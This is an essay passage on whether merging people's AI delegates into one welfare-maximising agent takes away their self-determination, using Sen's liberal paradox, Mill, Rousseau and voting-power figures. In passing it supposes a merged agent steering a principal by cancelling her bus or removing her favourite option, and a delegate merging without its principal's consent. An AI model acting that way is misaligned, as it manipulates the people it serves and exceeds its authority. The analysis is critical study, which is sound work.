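Pettit's idea of virtual control suggests that a person can control a result without intervening. A person has virtual control over an arrangement if they go along with it only because it gives them what they prefer, and would revise it if it stopped doing so. A driver whose car stays in its lane by itself has virtual control as long as she is watching the road and can take the wheel. She may not touch the wheel for an hour, but the car goes where she wants partly because she would correct it if it didn't.

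Ana has this sort of control only if she would notice a problem. The people with the weaker model in Project Deal apparently didn't notice one, so even a right to overrule their agents might not have helped them much. If Ana pays as little attention, her preferences affect her life less than her formal powers suggest, though she could still start paying attention and use those powers, which Carla's merged agent doesn't allow for.

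Now suppose that Ana is attentive. Her powers matter if Carla's agent is equivalent only by luck, because a change in Ben's feelings could move Carla to the city but couldn't move Ana without her agreement. Ana's powers are then valuable as insurance even if she never uses them, and someone who sees only instrumental value in choice can accept this.

If Carla's agent is equivalent in the stricter sense, this insurance is worth nothing, because Ana's powers would never get her anything that Carla wouldn't also get. The only difference left is that Ana has the right to decide where she lives and Carla doesn't. Some people will think a right that could never change anything is worthless. Others may compare Carla to an adult whose father is still their legal guardian and signs whatever they ask him to. Most adults would still hate this arrangement.

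But guardianship singles a person out as unfit to run their own affairs, which is probably a large part of why people would hate it. A merger treats all its principals alike and implies nothing about Carla's competence. Carla could still mind that she no longer decides what happens to her home, but her complaint is milder than the ward's, and milder than it would be if she could really lose the house because of Ben's wishes.

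## Whether a merged agent can leave people their own decisions

According to premise 4, neither the merged agent's conduct nor Ana's consent makes up for what she loses in a merger. A supporter of merging can dispute the claim about conduct. If Ana values choosing her own home, that choice belongs in her utility function along with the sea air and the view. A merged agent that maximises a sum including her utility will then leave her the choice, for the same reason that it won't put her in a damp house.

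### Adding the value of choosing to the sum

Suppose again that choosing is worth 2 to Ana, so the sea is worth 12 if she picks it and 10 if the agent puts her there. As before, Ben wants her in the city, and the agent gives the two of them equal weight. The agent also knows that Ana would pick the sea.

If having Ana in the city is worth 4 to Ben, leaving her the choice gives a total of 12 + 0 = 12 and imposing the city gives 7 + 4 = 11, so she keeps the choice. An agent that ignored the value of choosing would have moved her, because 11 beats 10, so the reply helps Ana here. But if Ben's wish is worth 6, imposing the city gives 7 + 6 = 13, and the agent moves her. Counting the value of choosing only means that others must gain more than 5, rather than more than 3, before the agent overrules her. Five hundred neighbours who each gain 0.01 from a quieter coast road gain 5 in total, and a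 few more neighbours would be enough to overrule her.

Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, formalize this more generally by having people rank pairs, each consisting of a result and the mechanism that produced it. These pairs are much like Sen's comprehensive outcomes.

Ana also has to specify which choices count. If choosing between any two homes is worth 2 to her, the agent can raise the total from 12 to 13 by removing the sea from her options. She would then pick the city over the farm, which gives her 7 + 2 = 9, and Ben would get 4. Ana would have made a choice, but only after the agent had removed her favourite. She could specify that choosing is worth nothing to her when her favourite is missing, which would prevent this trick, but she would have to anticipate other tricks too.

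### A choice that lasts while the total favours it

When Ben's wish is worth 4, Ana is free to choose the sea, but she loses that choice if he grows fonder of her company. She can also lose it if her own preference for the sea weakens enough. If the sea's value to her drops from 10 to 8, she still prefers it to the city, but leaving her the choice now gives only 8 + 2 = 10, against 11.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, discuss a similar case. A new law in an orthodox society lets women go out unescorted, and a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. Staying at home is worth 100 to her, and going out unpunished is worth 40. Pattanaik and Xu doubt that he has actually violated her right, because she would stay at home even if he couldn't punish her. They are still uneasy, because a right is an institution that people go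 on using as their preferences change. If going out came to be worth 120 to her, fear of him would keep her in. They call this a potential violation. Ana's position is similar when Ben's wish is worth 4, since the agent isn't stopping her from doing anything but is ready to.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the husband is breaking a rule and the agent is following one. Whether Ana should mind depends on what she valued. If she enjoys looking at homes and having the last word, she gets that in full when the total is 12 against 11, and 2 may be the right value for it. If she wants to be the one who decides where she lives, she doesn't have that even when she picks the sea, because the agent has already decided whether she may pick, and the total then includes 2 for something she doesn't have.

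The supporter can answer that the sum should also include the value to Ana of secure authority over her home. If that is worth 5 to her, her secure choice of the sea gives 15, which is more than 13. But the agent can't give her that security if it may take it back once Ben's wish is worth more than 8. It has to commit to not redoing the calculation. An agent that maximises the sum might well make this commitment if the security is worth enough to Ana, but it would then be following a fixed rule about her home.

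### The liberal paradox

The obvious rule is to give everyone a personal sphere, a set of decisions that the agent always leaves to them. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began from this idea. If you would like pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would rather yours were white. He then proved that three modest conditions can't all hold:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule for making social choices works whatever preferences people have.
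2. **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers x to y, the rule doesn't choose y when x is available.
3. **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes between which their own preference settles the matter.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude's discomfort pleases him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

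- Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he wants to read it. So "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
- Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he doesn't want to. So "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
- Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. So by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

Every outcome loses to another one, so there is nothing the rule can choose.

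Suppose that Prude's and Lewd's delegates merge as Dai described, and that the new agent decides where the book goes. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the weighted average of their utilities is higher for "Prude reads" whatever the weights are. The agent therefore never gives the book to Lewd. Depending on the weights, it either gives the book to Prude, overriding his decision not to read it, or gives it to nobody, overriding Lewd's decision to read it.

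A different formula wouldn't easily avoid this. The economist John Harsanyi showed that an agent with consistent goals under uncertainty has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if it satisfies the Pareto principle. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends this result to people who are unsure which probabilities to believe. Unless everyone agrees on which probabilities are most plausible, the agent can satisfy the Pareto principle only by giving somebody a weight of zero. Dai's merged agent averages its principals' probabilities and ignores nobody, so if they disagree, it must sometimes turn down a gamble that all of them would take. If a merged agent already has to break the principle in such cases, breaking it to protect people's own decisions is easier to justify. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle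 isn't acceptable as a universal rule.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to AI models trained on feedback from many people. A democratic training method that satisfies the Pareto principle can guarantee protection for the private preferences of at most one of them, so Mishra recommends aligning models with particular groups of users. Mishra's example, about how a model should describe a political party, doesn't produce a cycle, because one of the three possible answers is compatible with both the rights and the Pareto principle. The theorem doesn't depend on the example, but it only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences. This is weaker than Mishra's conclusion that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

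Critics have also attacked Sen's example. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives each person a separate "world" that nobody else's actions can alter, as with the colour of a bathroom, and points out that a single copy of a book doesn't fit because only one person can read it. Pattanaik and Xu similarly describe the problem as a planner's choice of how to allocate a single object. However, the paradox would remain with a second copy. Suppose that whatever Lewd does, Prude prefers not to read, and whatever Prude does, Lewd prefers to read. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, but both men would rather that only Prude did. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, derives a version of the same paradox for Pettit's republican account of freedom.

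The paradox arises only when two people each care more about the other's reading than about their own, which is probably rare. Ana's problem is more common. The agent moves her to the city because that makes the sum 13 instead of 12, but the Pareto principle doesn't require the move, since it leaves her worse off. Protecting a personal sphere conflicts with maximising the sum far more often than with following unanimous preferences.

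### Rights as limits on the options

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes several solutions, including Robert Nozick's, which puts rights first. People exercise their rights as they like, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. A merged agent built this way would let Ana and Ben each pick a home, and then maximise the sum over everything else, such as road tolls and shared bills. In Sen's example, Lewd would read the book, and the agent would accept this outcome even though both men would have preferred another.

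This answers the question about pink walls. It is harder to apply to the last available house by the sea, which can't be in both Ana's sphere and Ben's. They would need a further rule about who gets it, such as the ordinary rules of buying and selling, and the agent would have to respect that rule too.

An agent that may not choose Ana's home could still get the result it wants, without taking away her right to choose, by changing her circumstances. Suppose Ben's wish is worth 6 and the agent runs the bus to the coast, and only Ana uses that bus. If the agent cancels it, the value of the sea to Ana drops from 10 to 6, and she picks the city herself. The total is then 7 + 2 + 6 = 15, compared with 12 if the bus had kept running.

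### Rights as permitted moves

A second group of critics thinks Sen misdescribed what a right is. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that his version often conflicts with our ordinary idea of rights, and propose game forms instead. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the players' preferences. A person has a right if they may take certain actions and everyone else may not respond in certain ways.

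Pattanaik and Xu explain the difference with an example about shirts. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match, and the second wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, so each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst outcome. The first person's worst outcome is to wear blue while the second wears white, and the second person's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so both put on white. The second person would rather have worn blue next to the first person's white, and those two outcomes differ only in the second person's own shirt. By Sen's condition, society has failed to respect the second person's right. But both people chose their shirts without interference, and the second got the worse of those two outcomes through bad luck.

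If this account is correct, even an agent that correctly works out what Ana would have chosen and delivers it has not respected her right, because she never made a move. That supports premise 3, that a merger takes something away even if the result is the same. The account also gives engineers a definite requirement to implement. When Ana names a home that is available to her, the agent has to get it for her, whatever the sum is.

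But a move isn't worth much if it doesn't change the outcome. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) reports that most writers on the subject now prefer game forms, though some dispute this. It adds that people who can't influence the outcome may think they have little freedom even if they have many options. If a merged agent treats Ana's messages only as evidence of her tastes, she could send it thousands and still end up in the city.

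Game forms also help with the cancelled bus. Pattanaik and Xu consider an employee who may practise either Hinduism or Islam. The employee's right can forbid the employer to adopt a plan of dismissing the employee if the employee practises one religion but not the other. It can't forbid dismissal altogether, since there may be other grounds for it. Similarly, Ana's right could allow the agent to cancel the bus or keep it running whatever she decides, but forbid it to make the bus depend on her decision. An agent can still evade this rule by predicting her decision and cancelling the bus beforehand, so somebody would have to check its reasons as well as its actions.

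The paradox remains, because rights in this form can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) work out the conditions under which they do in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*. Sen also objected that such rights don't allow trade-offs, even between one violation and another, an objection Sugden (1993) discusses in *Rights*. A merged agent that could save ten people's homes by overruling Ana about hers would have to refuse. Most people will think that refusal is right in some emergencies and absurd in others.

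### Rights that people can trade away

Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle but made the rights waivable. Prude and Lewd can then sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both prefer to what would otherwise happen. The philosopher Brian Barry thought liberalism had never required rights that people can't waive. In his view, it protects people's own decisions from unwanted interference and leaves them free to bargain over those decisions.

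Sen objected that in Gibbard's system personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang replies that a person's right gives way only to other wishes that the same person ranks higher, which seems a good answer. Sen also pointed out that Lewd can't easily make sure that Prude reads the book. A merged agent could, but it would have to watch Prude reading, and that may be a reason not to want one.

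With a merged agent, it matters a lot whether people actually waive their rights. The agent might calculate that Ana would accept a deal and go ahead without asking her. She would get a result she likes without having waived any of her rights.

If the agent does ask, nearly everyone is better off by these numbers. Suppose Ben's wish is worth 6 and Ana has a right to the sea that she can sell. The city is worth 7 + 2 = 9 to her if she chooses it, so she will move for any payment above 3, and Ben will pay up to 6. The table compares a price of 4 with the alternatives, assuming that a payment is worth as much to Ana as it costs Ben and that choosing between two homes is also worth 2.

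| Arrangement | Ana's home | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent imposes the city | City | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Ana chooses and can't sell her right | Sea | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Ana chooses and sells her right for 4 | City | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| The agent withdraws the sea and lets her choose from the rest | City | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Paying Ana to accept the city is better than imposing it on her because she still gets to choose. An agent that counts the value of choosing therefore has a reason to make offers instead of giving orders. But it has just as good a reason to remove the sea as an option, because payments between Ana and Ben cancel out in the total. It has to pay her only if she has a right to the sea that doesn't depend on the total.

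A merged agent might be better at such deals than separate delegates. If 1,000 neighbours each gain 0.01 when Ana leaves the coast, the merged agent can charge each of them 0.004 and pay her 4. Separate delegates would find it harder to raise the money, since each neighbour enjoys the quieter road whether or not they contribute.

### Leaving out wishes about other people

The paradox would also disappear if people had no strong wishes about one another's private lives. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) assumes roughly this, taking preferences to be non-paternalistic and to depend on each person's interests separately. Under these assumptions, Mill's liberal principle permits every change that everyone favours, and some others.

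Real principals won't all be like that, but a merged agent could treat them as if they were and leave such wishes out of the sum. Philosophers call these wishes external preferences, and Chang places Ronald Dworkin among the writers who wanted to adjust utilitarianism in this way. An example from Bernard Williams shows why. He imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that it hates even knowing the minority exists. If the majority is large enough, the sum favours removing the minority. R. M. Hare answered that nobody really has desires strong enough for this, but Chang notes that a larger majority would make up for weaker desires.

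Such a filter would protect Ana from Ben's wish to have her nearby, but not from the 1,000 neighbours who want her off the coast road, because their wish for quicker journeys is about their own lives. It would also still violate the Pareto principle. If the agent counts only what Prude and Lewd want to read themselves, it gives the book to Lewd, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. The filter might also leave out things Ana wants the agent to count, such as Ben's need for company when he is ill.

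### Vetoes, reserved domains and exit

A right is of little use to Ana unless it survives the merger, and people can easily overlook whether it does. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, give an example based on the marriage laws that Mill attacked. Under those laws, a single woman decides how to invest her inheritance, but her husband decides once she marries. Under Mill's reform, she would still decide after marrying. The two laws look the same if we consider only what each person or couple can bring about from the start. Under both, the woman can stay single and invest as she likes, and the couple together can bring about any outcome. The laws differ only in who can change the investments after the wedding. Ana should likewise check what a merger agreement lets her decide after she joins, because having been able to keep the sea by staying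 out doesn't protect her once she is in.

With a veto, the agent proposes and she can refuse. If she already lives by the sea, the veto lets her stay there, and when Ben's wish is worth 6 and no money changes hands, this lowers their combined total from 13 to 12. The veto doesn't help her if she later wants a farm that the agent won't propose. Vetoes can cause larger losses when a plan needs many people to agree. Suppose a sea wall would be worth 20 to a town, and ten households would have to move, each losing 1. The net gain is 10. If each household holds out for 3, they demand 30 in total, which is more than the wall is worth, so the town doesn't build it.

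Vetoes over pooled property could be worse. In another of McQuillin and Sugden's examples, a seller keeps a veto over later sales of the goods and can use it to block sales to people of a class or religion the seller dislikes, even when the new owner wants to sell to them. If every principal kept such a veto over the money they put into a merger, the agent could hardly buy anything.

A reserved domain lets Ana start things as well as veto them. If she names a home, the agent has to act on her choice. Other people lose whatever they would have gained from deciding the matter jointly. This loss is zero if nobody else cares, 1 in Ben's case, and 5 with the 1,000 neighbours, who bring the total for the city to 17. If Ana can sell her decision, most of the loss disappears, and the parties may do better than under a merger without reserved domains. The principals can also limit the loss by reserving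 only a few matters. For example, Ana may want to choose her home and medical treatment but not her electricity supplier.

Letting people sell their decisions has its own dangers. McQuillin and Sugden adapt a case from the economist Friedrich Hayek in which a mine owner employs people only on terms that cover whether they go to church. In one version of the contract, a worker who has agreed to attend can't stop without the owner's consent. Hayek thought an employer could coerce people this way when other work was scarce. A merged agent that controls most of the good flats in a town would be similarly placed to buy up people's decisions. That is a reason to bar people from permanently selling a few rights, even though this also blocks some deals that both sides would want.

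A right to leave lets Ana take back her assets and hire her own delegate, but it protects her choice of home less than it seems to. She gets 12 if she leaves, and 7 plus the merger's other benefits if she stays in a merger that puts her in the city. If those benefits are worth more than 5 to her, she will stay and accept the city. So the more useful the merger is, the less her right to leave protects any particular decision.

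Free exit can also prevent joint gains that take time. McQuillin and Sugden describe a game in which an investor may hand one unit of wealth to an entrepreneur, who turns it into three and then either keeps everything or returns two. An investor who expects nothing back won't hand it over, so the entrepreneur never produces the two extra units. Ben would face the same problem if he let Ana have the house by the sea this year in return for help next year, because she could leave the merger before helping him. A notice period or a deposit would reassure him but would also make it harder for her to leave.

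For a decision like where to live, a reserved domain seems the best of these designs, as long as the agent may not steer Ana by changing the circumstances of her choice. The agent would then carry out her decision about her home much as her own delegate did, and it is hard to see what she would have lost there. But on that matter the agent isn't pursuing a compromise among its principals, so the delegates haven't really merged. Premise 4 therefore fails for decisions the agent must leave to her, but the objection about conduct still applies to everything the agent decides by the total.

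## Consenting to a merger and deciding jointly

Ana might agree to a merger that takes decisions away from her. If she reads the terms, thinks them over and signs, joining is one of the biggest decisions she ever makes about her own life, and stopping her would overrule it. A supporter of merging can therefore argue, contrary to premise 4, that her consent makes up for the loss.

The option to merge makes Ana freer today, since yesterday she could only keep her delegate and now she can keep it or merge. But using the option can take away later choices that she values. Suppose she would otherwise choose a home every five years, eight times in all, and making each choice is worth 2 to her, apart from the value of the home itself. If she merges for good and the agent picks all eight homes, she loses choices worth 16 in total and makes one decision instead, which is to merge. That decision may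 be worth more than 2, since it matters more than picking a home, but it would have to be worth at least 16 to make up for the loss on its own.

### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) considers the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery. Mill usually opposed interfering with choices that harm only the chooser, but he agreed with the law's refusal to enforce such a sale. He argued that society leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty and because choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His remaining a slave afterwards is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave.

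A merged agent doesn't own Ana or put her to work, and Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom. A merger that only bought her electricity would be one of these ordinary limits, but one that permanently controlled her home, money and medical treatment would come much closer to what worried him. His point about evidence would also apply, since if Ana can't leave, nobody can tell whether the merger is good for her from the fact that she is still in it ten years later.

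Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he held that people may enslave themselves, though nobody may enslave another person. Layman reports in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement* that Nozick later said this conclusion had never convinced him but that he couldn't see how to avoid it. Kershnar defends it in *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003), arguing that people can waive the right not to be enslaved. *Voluntary Enslavement* (2010) gives a more sympathetic example, in which someone promises years of service in return for a relative's medical treatment, the family's living expenses and their passage to America.

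This example exposes a weakness in Mill's argument. The servant is trading his liberty for something he wants more, not throwing it away, and nobody would give him much in return for a promise he could break whenever he liked. Ana may be in the same position if Ben will merge only on condition that she can't back out.

Joel Feinberg raised a different concern, about harm to other people. The public might have to pay to enforce slavery contracts, and people who lived among voluntary slaves might become less sensitive to suffering. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, answers that the parties can pay for enforcement themselves, and that we already tolerate many things that distress or coarsen bystanders. A merged agent would need little outside enforcement, since it already holds everyone's assets. But its effects on people who stay out could be much larger than a bystander's distress.

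Ellerman (2024) disagrees with Nozick and argues that some rights survive even a sincere attempt to give them up. On this view, any institution that in effect treats a person as a non-person is illegitimate, even if that person consents. Ellerman's main example is coverture, the doctrine behind the marriage laws that Mill attacked, which merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's and gave all the weight to his side. A merged agent that counts Ana's interests equally with Ben's treats her much better than coverture treated wives. But if it takes whatever she says only as evidence of her tastes, it doesn't treat her as someone who can settle her own affairs, and it might be illegitimate under Ellerman's principle for that reason.

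### Ulysses at the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be let go. When he begged, they tied him tighter. Most people think the crew respected his self-determination, so binding oneself can be a way of running one's own life. People now call an arrangement that binds someone against a lapse of judgement they foresee a "Ulysses contract". Frederick mentions the patient who enters a detoxification programme knowing that the staff will refuse all later pleas for drugs.

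Ulysses' case supports committing oneself in advance, which Ana can do without merging. Ulysses foresaw a madness that would last only while the ship was within earshot of the Sirens, and his crew were carrying out his own plan. Nobody expects Ana to be irrational if she asks for a farm ten years from now. If the merged agent refuses her, it will be because other people would lose by it, and her earlier plans need not be part of the reason. She might have good reason to bind herself if, say, she gambles and wants her savings out of reach, but her own delegate could guard them just as well if she told it to ignore her on that subject.

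### Mergers that end

Mill's argument has little force against a merger that Ana can leave whenever she likes. She keeps her future liberty, and her staying is again evidence that the merger is at least endurable to her. But a right to leave at will makes it hard for Ben to rely on her.

A fixed term is a compromise. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that agreements involving personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill doubted that any contract should be wholly irrevocable unless it concerned "money or money's worth". On that view, Ana could permanently pool her savings with Ben's, but she couldn't permanently sign away the choice of where to live. Frederick reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that people discover what kind of life suits them by trying it, and they make mistakes. Frederick therefore considers a lifelong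 slavery contract impermissible, even if some people would flourish under one, but accepts a contract for up to about five years, which anyone who is happy with it can renew.

Mill added that people who encourage others to rely on them take on obligations. If Ben turned down a house because Ana had promised to stay in the merger, she would owe him some consideration before leaving. Mill thought this obligation should make little difference to her legal freedom to go.

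A merger's term also has to end in practice, not just on paper. If the agent has spent Ana's savings on a sea wall, she can't take them back when the term ends. But if her assets are separable and she can easily get a new delegate, she gives up one of her eight decisions about her home in a five-year merger. Agreeing to it is then much like taking a job abroad for five years, and most people would think her consent enough. Premise 4 is false of mergers like this one.

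### When staying out is costly

Ana's consent counts for less if refusing would ruin her. Wei Dai has argued that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents, including humans, will be under pressure to become such agents, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They would probably do so before they understood what their utility functions should be. To merge, Ana would have to put numbers on the sea, the farm and the act of choosing. Her number for the farm would be a guess if she has never lived on one, and if she has never been without choice, she might value choosing at 0. The merged agent would then give it no weight.

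The pressure can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each principal gets 12 while nobody has merged. The first few to merge get 13, partly at the expense of outsiders, who get less as the merger grows. Once everyone else has joined, Ana gets 8 if she stays out and 9 if she joins. If joining is worth 1 more than staying out at every stage, each person has a reason to join, and they all end up with 9. They would do better to agree that nobody will merge for the time being, but a small group could gain by breaking the agreement. The example depends on members gaining largely by taking from outsiders. If merging creates enough new value for everyone to end up with 14, the pressure does much less harm.

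The pressure on Ana to merge doesn't mean that anyone has wronged her. Mill held that people who lose out in competition have no complaint unless the winners used force or fraud, and Ben is free to merge with whomever he likes. But pressure weakens the evidence that her consent provides. Her consent shows that she prefers the merger to being left outside it, but she may still wish that nobody had merged.

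Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, describe a person who can either become an engineer or be shot in the head. Someone who becomes an engineer under that threat is hardly the author of their career. Ana's alternative to merging is unlikely to be that bad. The more decent a life she could have with her own delegate, the more her signature counts as voluntary consent. A society that wanted mergers to be voluntary would therefore have to keep life outside them tolerable.

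### Mergers nobody asked for

Ana's delegate might also merge without asking her. It has her authority to sign contracts, and it may calculate that a merger would serve her well. She would not have consented to the merger, so the argument from consent would not apply.

The delegate could answer that Ana would have agreed to the merger. Lovett and Zuehl reject a similar defence of choosing legislators by lottery, that citizens would endorse the legislators' laws if they were better informed, because a policy expresses people's will only if their actual will helped to cause it. Ana could authorise a merger in advance, for instance by telling her delegate to join any group that meets certain conditions. But a general instruction to get her good deals doesn't plausibly include permission to stop working for her.

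Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines that France overthrows Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same vote as every other citizen. Stilz thinks the Libyans could still object, even if a majority in France and Libya combined had approved the annexation beforehand, since nearly all of that majority would be French. Similarly, giving Ana equal weight in a merged agent wouldn't answer her objection to being merged without being asked. Stilz also thinks people can come to accept a union that began wrongly, as in Hawaii, where 93% of voters supported statehood decades after the American annexation. Ana could likewise come to endorse a merger she never approved, provided she is free to say she doesn't endorse it.

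### Obeying only oneself

A supporter of merging could stop relying on individual consent and argue that people can also exercise self-determination jointly. Citizens of a democracy don't each choose the tax rate, but we still call them self-governing. Perhaps the principals of a merged agent govern themselves in the same way.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the boldest claim of this kind. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he looked for an association whose members unite yet obey only themselves. Everyone hands over all their rights to the whole community on the same terms, so nobody is subject to any other person. This sounds much like a merger, but Rousseau's citizens then make the laws themselves, and he didn't think anyone else could do it for them. He said the English were free only while electing Parliament. He would presumably have been even more critical of people who let an agent legislate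 for them permanently.

Mill argued that the self-government of a people is government of each person by all the rest. Rousseau held that outvoted citizens have misjudged what the common good requires. That could be true of a citizen who opposed a sea wall the town needs, but it is hard to believe that Ana has misjudged the common good if her neighbours outvote her and decide to move her inland.

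More recent writers treat the group as an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit show that a group's views can't simply be the majority view on each question. Suppose three people must decide whether to build the wall, and all agree they should build it only if storms are coming and it would withstand them. Ana believes both. Ben expects storms but thinks the wall would fail, and Carla thinks the wall would hold but expects no storms. One majority expects storms and another trusts the wall, yet two of the three oppose building it. To be consistent, the group must overrule a majority on something, so it can have a will that differs from its members' wills. Lovett and Zuehl object that this makes it mysterious why the group's autonomy should be worth anything to a member. For example, a merged agent could be autonomous even if Ana made none of its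 decisions.

Stilz locates the value of self-determination in individuals. People are "takers" of their institutions when they benefit from them and "makers" when they help create and sustain them. A professor may be happy for her department to make a hiring decision she disagrees with, but feel disrespected if the dean overrules it, even to appoint the candidate she wanted. Like Ana, who might lose something in an outcome-equivalent merger, the professor loses something despite getting the result she prefers, but her loss is a share in a joint decision. A merged agent that took over a department's hiring would also deprive the department's members of that share, so valuing joint decisions can be another reason to refuse a merger.

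Not everyone cares about being a maker. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, comparing his relationship with the state to one with a life insurance company. Someone with this attitude will want only good service from a merged agent. Stilz also doesn't require full democracy, only that the institution protects basic rights and that most people freely affirm it. A well-liked merged agent may still not qualify, because in Stilz's account citizens see the state as their own creation when their willing cooperation keeps it going, through taxes, voting and obedience to the law. Once a merged agent has its principals' assets, it may need no further cooperation from them.

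According to Lovett and Zuehl, two people jointly intend to paint a house blue if each aims for them to paint it together, each has a plan for doing part of it that fits the other's plan, and each will do their part if the other does. If the house turns blue as a result, they are its joint authors. They may not be if a third party keeps arranging the world so that their joint intentions come true. Lovett and Zuehl also imagine replacing a legislature with an algorithm, designed by a reliable deity, that always produces perfectly just laws. No citizen would have power over any other, but Lovett and Zuehl think something of value would disappear. A merged agent that runs a town is very similar to this algorithm.

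### The influence of one vote

Suppose the principals vote on what their agent does. Let n be the number of voters, with n odd, and suppose each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Ana's vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives the probability:

P = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from m. When n = 3, the other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so P = 2/4 = 1/2. For large n, P is close to √(2/(πn)), so quadrupling the number of voters roughly halves it.

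| Voters | Chance that Ana's vote decides | Chance that the result matches her vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain | 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 75% |
| 1,001 | About 1 in 40 | 51.3% |
| 1,000,001 | About 1 in 1,250 | 50.04% |
| About 8 billion | About 1 in 112,000 | 50.0004% |

In a large vote Ana gets what she wants about half the time while controlling practically nothing.

The critics Kurth cites point out that real voters don't toss coins. If each of a million others were 52% likely to vote for the city, a tie would be almost impossible. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polling forecasts instead and estimated that an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In the closest states the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

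A tiny chance of deciding a vote can still be worth having when the result affects everyone. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, discusses an article by Ord in which the chance of deciding an election is roughly proportional to 1/n. The total benefit of a better result grows with n, which offsets the smaller chance, so a public-spirited person can have good reason to vote in a country of any size. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ana's home, because the sea is worth 3 more to her than the city however many people vote, and a 1 in n chance of deciding is therefore worth only 3/n to her.

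A rule that gives everyone affected a say could easily put Ana's home to a vote, since Ben and the neighbours all have some interest in it. Stilz explores the problems with such rules in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*. In Nozick's example, a woman's choice among four suitors affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Lovett and Zuehl, who believe in joint authorship, don't want people's private lives put to a vote either. In such votes Ana would often lose, and then she wouldn't be an author of the result at all. Even when she won, she could easily have lost. The analogy with democracy therefore supports merging only for matters that people already share, such as the sea wall.

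### Participation without influence

A merged agent can give Ana more influence over where she lives than a vote would. If 1,000 neighbours each gain 0.001 from her moving to the city, they would outvote her 1,000 to 1. But their gains add up to only 1, so an agent that adds up utilities would leave her by the sea. Any advantage democracy has over a weighted sum must therefore be something other than a larger say for each person.

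One difference is participation. Citizens deciding jointly argue, change one another's minds and form joint intentions, whereas a weighted sum needs only a number from each person, which the agent may work out without asking. Another is contestation, the ability to challenge a decision and organise to reverse it. Citizens who lose this year may win next time, and they may still be authors of older laws they supported. If an agent's weights and utility functions are fixed, people who lose under them may go on losing forever.

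Principals could demand hearings, appeals and a vote every few years on whether to replace the agent. Lovett and Zuehl consider a similar case, in which villagers are ruled by elders they could easily remove. The villagers are joint authors of being ruled by the elders, but they aren't authors of what the elders decide unless they also determine the policies. Principals who debated and set a merged agent's policies would have more authorship of its decisions, but the agent would then be more like a civil service than the merged agent Dai describes.

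A sceptic will say that this participation is worth little without influence. Among a million voters, Ana could attend every hearing and almost certainly not change whether the wall is built. Rousseau thought that people become less free as the state grows, because each has a smaller share in making the laws but must obey them just as fully. Lovett and Zuehl reply that what matters is how much influence the joint intention has. If 600,000 people jointly intend to build the wall and it is built for that reason, each of them is an author of it, just as each player in a large marching band is an author of the music.

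They may be right that joint authorship is valuable, but it is a different good from the one Ana stands to lose. A musician who loves playing in a band doesn't decide what to have for dinner by playing in it. Joint authorship also takes effort, and people who merged to avoid making decisions are unlikely to attend hearings. It could matter most in a merger of three friends who share a house, where each has a good chance of casting the deciding vote and can persuade the others over breakfast.

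## Experiments on what people pay to decide for themselves

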